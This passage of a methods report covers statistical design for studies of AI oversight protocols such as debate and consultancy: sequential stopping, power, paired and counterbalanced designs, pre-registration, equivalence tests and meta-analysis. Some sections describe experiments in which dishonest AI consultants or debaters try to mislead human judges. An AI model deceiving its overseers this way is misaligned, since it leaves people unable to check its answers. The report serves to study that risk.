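A *sequential design* lets researchers analyse the data at planned points and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Repeated testing produces too many false positives unless the significance threshold is adjusted. If a protocol has no effect, testing at the 0.05 level halfway through and again at the end gives a significant result about 8% of the time, and five evenly spaced tests give one about 14% of the time.

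One standard solution, Pocock's rule, uses the same stricter threshold at every look. For two looks it is about 0.029, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. Another, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, sets a much stricter threshold at the first look (about 0.005) and leaves the final one almost unchanged (0.048). The next table applies both rules to the comparison of 74% with 84%, assuming independent judgments and 80% power.

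| Design | Largest sample per condition | Chance of stopping halfway if debate helps by 10 points | Average sample in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 257 | – | 257 |
| Pocock, two looks | 285 | 46% | 219 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, two looks | 259 | 21% | 232 |

If debate has no benefit, these designs save almost nothing, because they stop early only for a significant result. Researchers can add a rule for stopping when a benefit has become unlikely, but this reduces power somewhat. Early stopping also exaggerates the estimated effect. Under Pocock's rule, a study that stops halfway in debate's favour must have an observed benefit of at least 10.4 points, whatever the true benefit is.

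Sequential designs work better with crowdworkers, whom researchers can recruit in batches, than with a small group of trained judges who all work at the same time. When each judge answers several questions, researchers should run each interim analysis only after a batch of judges has finished, and they should include these analyses in the simulation.

Recruiting in stages makes a design sequential only if researchers specify in advance which early result would end the study. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes a detective-story experiment whose registered stopping rule was to release the study to 20 people and then to the remaining 380. This is a sensible way to catch technical faults, but it saves no judgments unless an early result can end the study. Researchers can also use an early batch to re-estimate how much judges vary. If they do this without comparing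 the conditions, they can adjust the sample size with almost no effect on the false positive rate. Recchia and colleagues could have learned this way, after their first wave of 67 people, that scores varied much less than they had assumed.

### When the effect size is unknown

Researchers can do a power analysis for exploratory work even when nobody knows how large a new effect will be. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) studied a new phenomenon without a precise estimate of the effect size. The researchers planned for an effect of $d$ = 0.35, which required 130 people per group, and aimed for 150. For a right-or-wrong answer near 50% accuracy, $d$ = 0.35 would be a difference of 17.5 percentage points.

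Researchers can do a power analysis without predicting the true effect, so the objection isn't decisive. They only have to decide which effects the study should be able to detect, and they can do that without earlier data. The decision is harder when a protocol is far from practical use and nobody can say what a gain of 5 points would be worth. In that case, Giner-Sorolla and colleagues suggest considering which effects other teams could afford to follow up. If most teams can pay for about 500 independent judgments, few of them could build on a benefit much smaller than 10 points.

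The budget often fixes the sample size. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to detect $d$ = 0.2, which takes 787 people, but can pay for only 500. That sample has 61% power for $d$ = 0.2 and 80% power for $d$ = 0.25. For answers near 50% accuracy, the smallest benefit detectable with 80% power rises from 10 to 12.5 percentage points, and the researcher has to decide whether the study is still worth running. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues recommend reporting such a calculation openly instead of pretending that a power analysis determined the sample size.

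If a team cannot afford enough power to detect any plausible benefit, it can still run a pilot to check the task, without testing whether the protocol works. Lakens adds that a small dataset may become valuable later if researchers share it and someone is likely to combine it with similar studies. To make oversight studies combinable, teams would need to use comparable questions and protocols and publish every judgment, labeled by judge and question.

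## Comparing judges with themselves: within-subject and paired designs

For a fixed budget, a *within-subject design*, in which each judge works under several protocols, often has more statistical power than a *between-subject design*, in which each judge works under only one. This is because differences in skill between judges largely cancel out when each judge's results are compared across protocols. In oversight studies, however, judges remember questions they have already answered, so they cannot answer the same question independently under a second protocol. Experience with one protocol may also change how a judge handles the next.

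### Why pairing helps

Let $X$ be a judge's accuracy under debate and $Y$ the accuracy under consultancy. The variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).$$

The covariance between $X$ and $Y$ is zero when they come from separate groups of judges. When the same judge supplies both, it is usually positive, because a careful reader tends to do well under either protocol. If a judge's skill adds the same amount to $X$ and $Y$, it cancels out of the difference. Skill that helps with only one protocol still adds noise to the comparison, as when a judge is good at weighing two arguments but no better than others at questioning a consultant.

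For single right-or-wrong answers, the usual paired test is McNemar's. Let $\psi$ be the share of pairs in which only one answer is right (the only pairs the test counts) and $\Delta$ the true difference in accuracy. If the protocols are equally good, the disagreements split evenly, and the standard error of the measured difference over $n$ pairs is $\sqrt{\psi/n}$. If the true difference is $\Delta$, the standard error is $\sqrt{(\psi-\Delta^2)/n}$. For 80% power, $\Delta$ has to equal 1.96 times the first plus 0.84 times the second, which gives

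$$n=\frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\Delta^2}\right]^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Suppose that in 20% of pairs only the debate answer is right, and in 10% only the consultancy answer is right. Then $\psi$ is 0.30, $\Delta$ is 0.10, and the study needs 233 pairs. The next table shows the formula's results for accuracies of 74% and 84%.

| Pairs that disagree | Correlation between the two answers | Pairs needed |
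|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0 | 262 |
| 30% | 0.11 | 233 |
| 25% | 0.27 | 194 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 155 |

Two separate groups need 257 judgments each. If the two answers in a pair are uncorrelated, a paired design needs the same total, in the form of 257 pairs. A correlation of 0.11 reduces that total by about a tenth. This report earlier assumed correlations of 0.05 and 0.10 between answers by the same judge, so collecting one debate and one consultancy from each judge requires only slightly fewer judgments than using separate groups.

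The reduction in the number of judges is much larger when each judge answers several questions under each protocol. Every additional question per judge raises the design effect when the groups are separate, but most of that increase disappears when the same judges use both protocols. The next table gives the total number of judges needed to detect the same 10-point difference, with an intraclass correlation of 0.10 and each judge's questions divided equally between the two protocols.

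| Questions per judge | Separate groups | Same judges, equal benefit for all | Same judges, benefit varies by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 282 | 231 | 239 |
| 8 | 110 | 58 | 66 |
| 20 | 76 | 24 | 31 |

(The last column assumes that the benefit of debate has a standard deviation of 10 points across judges. The smallest samples would need about two more judges than shown.)

At the prices assumed earlier, $100 to train a judge and $20 per judgment, 66 judges with eight questions each would cost $17,160, compared with $28,600 for 110 judges. These numbers all assume that the benefit is the same for every question. If it varies between questions, that variation limits power in a within-subject design too.

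### Rotating the questions

After a debate about a story, the judge knows the arguments and perhaps the answer, so a consultancy on the same question would partly test memory. In a drug trial, a patient can often wait until one drug has left the body before taking the other, but no waiting period reliably makes a judge forget what they have learned about a question.

Researchers therefore give each judge different questions under each protocol, and rotate the protocols so that every question appears under all of them. This is *counterbalancing*. With three protocols, the plan is a *Latin square*:

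| | First set of questions | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
| Group B | Consultancy | No help | Debate |
| Group C | No help | Debate | Consultancy |

Each protocol appears once in every row and once in every column. A strong group of judges or an easy set of questions therefore helps all three protocols equally. If the judges work through the sets from left to right, each protocol also comes first, second and third once, so steady improvement with practice helps them equally too.

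In this square, judges who move on from debate always go to consultancy, so whatever they learn from debate helps them most directly in consultancy. Adding three groups that rotate the other way (debate, no help, consultancy, and so on) corrects this imbalance by making each protocol follow each of the others equally often. Researchers should also randomly assign judges to groups and questions to sets.

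The analysis has to match the design. McNemar's test suits a study with one pair of answers per judge or per question. When each judge answers several questions under each protocol, researchers can use a paired test to compare each judge's average accuracy between protocols, or fit a mixed model with terms for judges and questions.

### What different paired designs can show

A *before-and-after* comparison keeps the judge and the question the same and tests whether answers changed during a session. Carro and colleagues used it to test debate and consultancy separately, and their counts show how much power depends on $\psi$. A quarter of the debate judges changed their answer, nearly always to the correct one. In consultancy, 42.5% changed, 16 to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. With so many changes in both directions and only 80 judges, the consultancy test had about a 60% chance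 of detecting a 16-point gain, the size they reported for debate.

Even a large before-and-after study cannot show that one protocol beats another. Judges may improve because they thought about the question for longer, and they might have improved as much with a consultant. To compare protocols, researchers must compare the changes under each, using separate groups or rotated questions. Asking for a first answer may also alter the second. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which people relied less blindly on AI advice if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. A protocol tested this way may therefore work less well when judges don't commit to an answer first.

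*Rotating conditions across questions* compares protocols while keeping the judge the same. Strictly, the result applies to judges who have experience with more than one protocol.

Researchers can also *give the same question to different judges*, one under each protocol. This cancels out differences in question difficulty but not differences between judges. If difficulty varied with a standard deviation of 15 points and affected both protocols equally, about 29% of pairs would disagree and the study would need 227 pairs. The saving is modest, but the design works even if each person judges only once, which avoids carry-over entirely.

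### Critiques written by a model

Two OpenAI studies of AI-assisted judging used pairing in different ways. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find faults in short summaries of texts. Each question had three summaries: one written by a model, one by a person, and one by a person who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. Six people who had not seen the text before worked on each question, so that one person checked each summary with help and another checked it without. The help was a set of up to eight critiques written by a model.

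People found the planted flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% without, each with a standard error of 5 points. If the two figures were independent, the 95% interval for the 18-point gain would run from about 4 to 32 points. But the same planted flaws appeared in both conditions, and some were presumably harder to find than others. If the correlation between the conditions were 0.3, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 30 points. The help does not seem to have made people accept bad criticisms, since those who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid with help and 73% without.

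Saunders and colleagues first had people compare answers with the help of critiques, using the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Human-written critiques produced a significant improvement, but model-written ones produced only small gains within the noise. The team dropped the task because it needed far more labelling. Counting the faults people found was much more sensitive. In one early test, the average rose from 0.74 to 1.31 faults per summary, an increase of about six standard errors. However, the largest increase in the main experiment was in minor faults, so the count is a weaker guide than the planted flaws to whether people would judge an answer correctly.

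In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had paid programmers review computer code with or without suggestions from a model called CriticGPT. Raters then saw four reviews of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, and scored each from 1 to 7. People's ratings are more consistent within such a comparison than across separate ones. A lenient rater gives all four reviews high scores, so the leniency cancels out when the scores are compared. The rater also compares the reviews at one sitting instead of solving the same problem four times, so memory of earlier attempts doesn't distort the comparison.

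This reduces noise from the raters, but not from the programmers who wrote the reviews. Programmers with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than those without it. Their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, though they reported fewer imaginary bugs. Jain and colleagues later counted this among the mixed results of AI assistance, because the model improved people's work but the teams found no more than the model did alone.

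### What judges carry over

Judges improve with practice. In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn experiment, where workers rotated through the conditions, accuracy rose by about 4 points between a worker's first ten tasks and last ten. Balancing the order of the protocols cancels this improvement if it is the same under every protocol, but not if judges learn something under one protocol that makes them more accurate under another.

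Suppose judges who have seen debates learn to look for flaws in arguments and are then 6 points more accurate in consultancies. If half of the judges start with debate, average accuracy in consultancy rises from 74% to 77%. Debate's measured advantage falls from 10 points to 7, and the study needs almost twice as many judgments to detect it. More judgments would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 3 points too low.

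Researchers can look for such effects by comparing judges who started with debate with those who started with consultancy. But this compares separate groups, so it loses the advantage of comparing judges with themselves. With 58 judges and eight questions each, the chance of detecting the 6-point lesson would be about 9%, so a non-significant result is very weak evidence that there is no carry-over. Researchers can also separately report results from the first protocol each judge used, which are free of carry-over but much less precise.

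A judge who has trusted a dishonest consultant may also become suspicious and go on to doubt an honest debater. In a survey after the single-turn experiment, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues did not test whether that mistrust spread to tasks without arguments, but the workers learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they knew when an argument had misled them. Withholding the correct answers until the end would probably reduce both suspicion and learning, but it would leave the judges less practised, which matters if the study is meant to represent trained overseers.

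Fatigue limits how many questions each judge can answer. The code reviews in McAleese and colleagues' study took a median of about 50 minutes, so eight of them would fill most of a working day. Balancing the order spreads fatigue evenly across the protocols, but tired judges still guess more, which shrinks the measured difference between protocols.

Long studies also lose people. Only 102 of the 194 workers in the single-turn experiment completed at least ten tasks in every condition. A judge who leaves after one protocol can't be compared with themselves under another. Excluding such judges removes them from every protocol, so the comparison remains fair for those who stayed, though they may be unusually patient. A mixed model can still use the incomplete records.

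### When the fact-checkers improved

The clearest evidence that practice can change a result comes from a Google DeepMind study in which Jain and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Another AI system had already checked all 1,918 sentences and was right about 87.7% of them. The researchers were most interested in the 280 sentences on which it was least confident, because people did better than the system on those.

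They first used ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI system's work. On the 280 difficult sentences, people working alone were right 67.3% of the time. Those who saw the system's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time (p = 0.023). No other kind of help made a significant difference, including a version of debate with two opposing arguments (64.9%).

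The 6-point gain would not be statistically significant after a correction for nine comparisons. Its standard error was about 2.6 points, so the minimum detectable difference was about 7 points. Each person rated roughly 16 of the difficult sentences, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.06. If the same 144 or so people had divided their time between working alone and seeing the evidence, the standard error could have been about 1.8 points and the minimum detectable difference about 5. Using separate groups reduced power somewhat, but it prevented people who had seen the AI system's searches from using what they had learned when they worked alone.

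In a later wave, the researchers opened the tasks to the whole pool and let people join several experiments. Accuracy without help was 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. The evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy. Showing people everything, including the AI system's verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% without help to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

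Jain and colleagues conclude that help that benefits beginners may be useless or harmful to practised raters. This is plausible, and the harm from showing everything is fairly well supported. It is less certain that the benefit from evidence disappeared. The later estimate was 0.08 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from about −0.28 to 0.44, so a benefit as large as the original estimate of 0.31 is not ruled out, although the two analyses differ in some details. Practice may not be the only reason for the higher accuracy, since better raters may have been more likely to return.

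Practice may also account for much of the study's main result, a 2-point gain in accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge this possibility. They let the AI system decide the sentences it was confident about and used a majority vote of people for the rest. Accuracy across all sentences was 89.3% with unassisted people and 91.3% with people who saw the evidence (p = 0.001). But the unassisted ratings came from the first wave, while the assisted ones came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. In the final wave, when both groups worked at the same time, the figures were 90.3% and 90.5%. Drawing on the same pool of people at different times does not make a within-subject design, because the unassisted condition always comes first, when people have less experience.

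### One debate per judge

Carro and colleagues avoided these problems by having each participant judge a single debate or consultancy, so nothing could carry over between debates. They had good reason to do this, because they wrote ten questions on each of ten topics, and the false answers within a topic all rested on the same false belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. A judge who learned in one debate that the belief was false could have answered several of the other questions without reading any arguments.

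Judges can reuse facts from one question when answering another on the same topic, which is a reason to give each judge only one question per topic. This still allows up to ten questions per judge. Michael and colleagues prevented such reuse by limiting judges to one question per story. Judges can still become more suspicious or more skilled.

Whether the stricter rule is worth its cost depends mostly on how much training the judges need. Crowdworkers need little, so the $3,600 study of 514 judgments described earlier could use a different person for each judgment, which would rule out order effects. At the prices assumed for trained judges, 514 people judging once each would cost $61,680, more than three times as much as 66 judges who each answered eight questions under rotated protocols.

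When participants judge only once, they are also all beginners, whereas a developer's overseers would probably work for months and be deceived many times. To learn how protocols work for such overseers, researchers have to follow judges over many sessions while running the protocols side by side.

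## Pre-registration, and how to report a null result

After settling its design and sample size, a team still has to decide which judges to exclude, how to score a judge who ends at exactly 50%, when to stop recruiting, and what to do if the planned model fails to converge. Researchers who make these decisions after seeing the data can easily favour the result they hoped for without noticing. *Pre-registration* is a dated public record of these decisions, made before data collection.

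### What a pre-registration fixes

For the comparison of debate with consultancy planned earlier, the primary outcome might be final accuracy, with an answer of exactly 50% counting as half right. The team would register a sample of 100 judges, each answering 10 questions from a pool of 60, and commit to ending recruitment there without looking at accuracy before then. They would exclude people who fail an attention check given before the arguments. They would specify a mixed model with terms for judges and questions, and a simpler model in case the first one fails. They should also state the smallest effect of interest, which they will need if the result is null.

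Pre-registration limits false positives but does not increase statistical power. Recchia and colleagues pre-registered their first experiment, but its comparison of two protocols had only about 28% power to detect a 4-point difference. Pre-registration also doesn't fix a poor task. The dishonest consultants in the New York University team's coding pilots were unconvincing, and pre-registering the pilots would not have changed that.

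In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the registered ranking of analyses determined which of two p-values was the primary result. One outcome was how far participants moved towards the correct answer between their first and final probabilities, measured in log-odds. Participants with AI-written research guidance improved slightly less than those without it. The team had registered a t-test as the primary analysis, which gave a p-value of 0.09, and a mixed model as a secondary one, which gave 0.010. The estimated difference was almost the same in both, but the standard error was about 0.09 in the t-test and 0.06 in the mixed model.

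The t-test is more trustworthy here because it uses one number per participant. The mixed model has no term for differences in how much participants improve, so it treats 48 improvements by the same person as nearly independent. The plan ranked the t-test first, so the main result is a null. Without that ranking, the team could have used the mixed model to report that the guidance was harmful.

### When the plan has to change

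Recchia and colleagues list their deviations from the pre-registration in an appendix. For the first experiment, they had registered a logically inconsistent model, and they report that correcting it did not meaningfully change any result. They had also planned to recruit people who had already taken a reasoning test and had no experience with medicine, law or Lojban. So many people dropped out at the test stage that the team opened the experiment to other British users of the recruitment platform and moved the tests to the end. Some participants may therefore have known one of the subjects, but their accuracy before using the chatbot was only 55%, so few can have known much.

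In the second experiment, the team deviated from its pre-registration by offering a new bonus in the second wave. It also added ten people who worked without AI, which was not in the pre-registration. The team discloses both changes and reports the two waves separately as well as together.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* also lists changes from the registered plan, with a reason for each. The researchers halved the $1 bonus for a correct verdict to save money, recruited in four stages instead of two, and reported percentage points instead of odds ratios. These changes probably made little difference, but the exclusions matter more. The team had planned to exclude people who failed a comprehension or attention check, but did not define either check in the registration. In practice, people who failed the comprehension check could not start the experiment, and the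 unregistered reading-speed limit mentioned earlier accounted for 29 of the 31 later exclusions.

The main result does not seem to depend on that limit. If the rewritten arguments had not affected the 29 fast readers at all, including them would have lowered the average shift in verdicts from 8.6 points to about 8, which would still have been significant. But a vague rule leaves readers to work this out themselves. An exclusion rule should be precise enough that a stranger could apply it to the raw data and get the same sample.

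### Registered reports

An ordinary pre-registration commits only the researchers. A journal can still reject the paper because the result is null, or the team may never write it up. In a *registered report*, the journal reviews the question, the design and the planned analysis before data collection. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the team follows the plan. After the study, a second review checks that the team did so and that the conclusions follow from the data.

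Reviewers of a registered report can point out problems while there is still time to fix them. In oversight studies, these might be a power analysis for the wrong comparison, as in the study by Carro and colleagues, or too few questions. The promise to publish whatever the result also keeps null results in the literature, so that later teams do not plan around inflated effects. However, the team has to wait for the first review before it can start. AI conferences generally review finished papers, so a team that wants this commitment will usually have to find a journal that offers it.

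### Testing for no meaningful difference

A significance test can provide evidence against a difference of zero, but not for it. An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a simple version, *two one-sided tests*. Suppose a team has registered 5 percentage points as its smallest effect of interest. The team tests whether it can reject a loss of 5 points or more, and separately whether it can reject a gain of 5 points or more. If both tests are significant at the 0.05 level, the team can conclude that the true difference lies between −5 and +5 points.

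In the study by Michael and colleagues, debate with GPT-4 as the expert was 2 points less accurate than consultancy, with a standard error of 6.4 points. The distances from the two bounds, in standard errors, are

$$z_L=\frac{-2-(-5)}{6.4}=0.47 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_U=\frac{-2-5}{6.4}=-1.09.$$

Equivalence would require the first test statistic to be above 1.645 and the second to be below −1.645. The p-values are 0.32 and 0.14, so the data reject neither a 5-point loss nor a 5-point gain. They do not reject a difference of zero either.

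Both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side. Combining this check with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes, and oversight research has an example of each. The table uses bounds of ±5 points and treats the published standard errors as correct.

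| Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate and consultancy, GPT-4 as expert | −2 | −12.5 to +8.5 | Not shown | Not shown |
| With and without research guidance | −1 | −2.6 to +0.6 | Not shown | Yes |
| Fact-checking with and without the AI system's evidence | +2 | +1 to +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Debate and consultancy, human experts | +10 | +2 to +19 | Yes | Not shown |

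The first two rows would both appear as "no significant difference" in an abstract, but only the second supports a claim that the difference is small. The difference in the third row is statistically significant but smaller than the smallest effect of interest.

Equivalence takes a large sample. If the true difference is zero, the number of judgments per condition for 80% power is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\Delta^2},$$

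where $\Delta$ is the bound. The 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84 because both tests have to succeed, so each may fail only one time in ten. With 80% accuracy in both conditions and a bound of 5 points, the study needs about 1,100 independent judgments per condition. Michael and colleagues had 163 sessions with GPT-4 in total. A small true difference raises the requirement further, because it brings the result closer to one of the bounds.

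| Bounds | Judgments per condition if the true difference is 0 | If it is −2 points |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 3,000 | 19,800 |
| ±5 points | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| ±10 points | 270 | 320 |

The main reason to register equivalence bounds in advance is that anyone can obtain equivalence by widening them after seeing the data. With bounds of ±13 points, the GPT-4 comparison would pass, although even a perfect judge could have beaten consultancy by only about 12.5 points. Where possible, the bounds should come from the costs and benefits of the protocol. Lakens suggests that researchers who cannot justify a bound this way use the smallest effect that their resources let them study.

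For replications, another convention sets the bound at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. Lakens gives the example of an experiment with 21 people per condition, which reported that exposure to organic food made people's moral judgments much harsher. A replication with 184 people found no significant effect and rejected effects as large as that bound. By this convention, a replication of the human debates would use a bound of about 8 points.

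Developers who want a cheaper protocol may care only about avoiding losses, in which case one of the two tests is enough. They should be careful about using it for a series of replacements, because small losses can add up. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, describe this concern in medicine, where a series of treatments, each "not much worse" than the last, could end with one that does not work. Evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In oversight, five successive replacements that each lost 4 points would all pass with a 5-point margin but lose 20 points in total.

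### Intervals and Bayes factors

A team can also report the confidence interval and let readers choose their own equivalence bounds. For the GPT-4 comparison, the 95% interval of −14.5 to +10.5 points shows that the study was inconclusive, and it is useful whether a reader cares about effects of 3 points or 10. An equivalence test extracts no more information from the data, but it requires the researchers to state which effects matter to them, so it makes sense to report both.

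A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. One is usually that there is no difference. The other has to specify how large a difference might be, and the answer can depend heavily on that choice. These are approximate Bayes factors for the GPT-4 comparison:

| Alternative to "no difference" | Support for "no difference" |
|---|---|
| Debate helps by exactly 10 points | 5.5 to 1 |
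| Debate helps by about 10 points (standard deviation 5) | 3.6 to 1 |
| A small effect in either direction (average 0, standard deviation 5) | 1.2 to 1 |
| Any effect, even a huge one (average 0, standard deviation 30) | 4.6 to 1 |

The data favour no difference over a benefit of about 10 points, but they hardly distinguish no difference from a small effect. A common convention treats ratios below 3 as barely worth mentioning. The last row shows how an unrealistic alternative can make a null result look stronger. That alternative gives a lot of weight to effects of 30 points or more, which the data easily contradict.

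Bayes factors are useful for comparing two specific predictions, for example that debate with AI experts helps as much as debate with human experts, or that it doesn't help at all. They do not give the probability that a hypothesis is true, which also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Bayesian methods can also estimate the effect. If all differences were equally plausible before the study, there would now be a 54% chance that the true difference is within 5 points of zero, a 14% chance that debate is better by more than 5 points, and a 32% chance that it is worse by more than 5 points.

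Harms and Lakens show how much the choice of question matters by analysing one simulated trial of meditation for back pain in several ways. The difference was not significant (p = 0.10). An equivalence test rejected any difference large enough for patients to notice. The Bayes factor favoured no effect over an effect like that of earlier therapies, but only by 2.95 to 1. These results are consistent because each method compares the data with different hypotheses.

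Harms and Lakens also advise against writing that a difference was "equivalent to zero" without stating the bounds. Michael and colleagues could have written: "Judges were 2 points less accurate with AI debate than with AI consultancy (95% interval −14.5 to +10.5). We cannot rule out a benefit or a loss of 5 points."

### What shared data add

Even a well-reported result can have more than one explanation, and other researchers often need the individual judgments to test the alternatives. In the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, for example, participants answered 100 four-choice questions with a chatbot's help and then 100 different ones alone, and learned the correct answer after each. One group answered specialised exam questions, and the other had five minutes to answer each question about stories that usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

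| | Exam questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain the 18-point gain on the exam questions. Even if the four participants had always given the same answers, which would leave only 100 independent judgments per condition, the gain would be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. But four people per task are too few to show how much others would benefit.

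Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five people in each group for doing too well; these two had scored 84% and 89% without help. The researchers acknowledge that excluding them made it harder to observe cases where the model failed to help. With them included, unassisted accuracy would have been about 63% and 57%. A registered rule to exclude anyone who beats the model unaided would have removed the same two people without anyone having to decide after seeing the results.

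Participants said they had cross-examined the chatbot, asked it for specific facts and restarted conversations to look for contradictions. Bowman and colleagues gave their data, including a replication, to Recchia and colleagues, who counted the messages in each conversation. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong (p = 0.013). In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 (p < 0.001). The reading questions showed no clear difference.

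Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. By a rough calculation, this could explain the whole gain. People who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest will score 57% on a four-choice test. If they accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they will score about 76%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed. For the reading questions, the same calculation gives 72%, below the observed 77%, so participants probably did more than defer to the model when they didn't know the answer.

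The strategy works only while people know things the model does not, and it does not require them to find any errors in the model's reasoning. It would therefore be of little use for overseeing a much more capable system.

The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, though. People talk longer about questions they find hard, and they get hard questions wrong more often, so the same pattern would appear even if they had questioned the model skilfully. The tests also treat about 400 conversations as independent, although they came from four people. Recchia and colleagues' own first experiment offers some support. They chose subjects that participants knew little about and taught them the questioning strategies from the earlier study, and participants still did worse than the model alone. But these were crowdworkers who spent about seven minutes on each question, so the studies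 differ in other ways too.

To test directly whether the gains come from questions that people could not answer themselves, a study would collect each person's unaided answer and confidence level on a question before the conversation about it. Bowman and colleagues used different questions in the two conditions, so their data cannot settle this, but the data did suggest an explanation that a table of averages would not have shown.

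### Pooling small studies

Shared data also make it easier to combine studies. A *meta-analysis* averages their estimates and gives more weight to the precise ones. If study $i$ finds a difference $d_i$ with standard error $s_i$, the combined estimate is

$$\hat d=\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{s_i^2+\tau^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effect across studies.

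Suppose ten teams each repeat the GPT-4 comparison at its original size, with a standard error of 6.4 points. If the true effect is the same everywhere, the combined standard error is 6.4/√10, or about 2.0 points, and the 90% interval extends 3.3 points either way. Together, the studies could show that the average difference is smaller than 5 points, even though each could establish almost nothing alone. If the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval extends 4.2 points either way. That is still narrow enough to rule out an average difference of 5 points if the estimated average is close to zero, but debate could then help noticeably in some settings and hurt in others.

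*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI system, and to do worse than the AI system when it was better. The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues fits this pattern. The model was much more accurate than unaided participants, and assisted participants scored 0.20 standard deviations below the model. Bowman and colleagues' results on reading questions do not fit, because the model was better than people alone and the combination still beat both.

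*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find papers, extract the results and update the meta-analysis as new studies appear. Its October 2026 version covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all absent from the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI system alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extraction errors may remain.

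These averages are a poor basis for planning an oversight study. About 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and crowdworkers tended to benefit less than others. As with Cohen's $d$, the size in percentage points depends on what counts as one observation. An effect of 0.53 standard deviations would be about 26 points for single answers near 50% accuracy, but less than 3 for averages over 48 questions.

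Pooling does not remove publication bias either. The 2026 analysis found signs that smaller studies reported different effects from larger ones, which can happen when small null results go unpublished. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers that report standard deviations or enough information to calculate them, so an oversight study that reports only two accuracies and a p-value may be impossible to include.

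### Objections to pre-registration

An ordinary pre-registration takes a few days to write, so it causes little delay even when AI models are changing quickly. The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, and the registration can account for very little of that time. Researchers can fairly object to registered reports when the question concerns one particular model, which may be obsolete before the first review is finished.

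Instead of naming a model, a plan can also commit the team to using the strongest one available when recruitment begins, and specify what the team will do if that model's dishonest arguments fail to mislead judges in a pilot. Some findings about people may still hold for newer models. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same overall pattern with mostly older kinds of AI and again with generative AI.

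Researchers who pre-register a study can still run unplanned analyses, as long as they label them exploratory, as Recchia and colleagues did. The paperwork is also a small burden next to the cost of paying judges. Still, critics who find pre-registration bureaucratic and worry that it discourages exploration have a point about early work. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answers so that participants would try out new strategies, and a detailed analysis plan would have added little.

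A more serious concern is that a registration can make a study look rigorous when the plan is too vague to constrain the researchers, as with the undefined attention checks in the detective-story experiment. Researchers can largely prevent this by writing the analysis code in advance, running it on simulated data and registering it with the plan. The code cannot run until they have decided exactly whom to exclude and how to score every answer.
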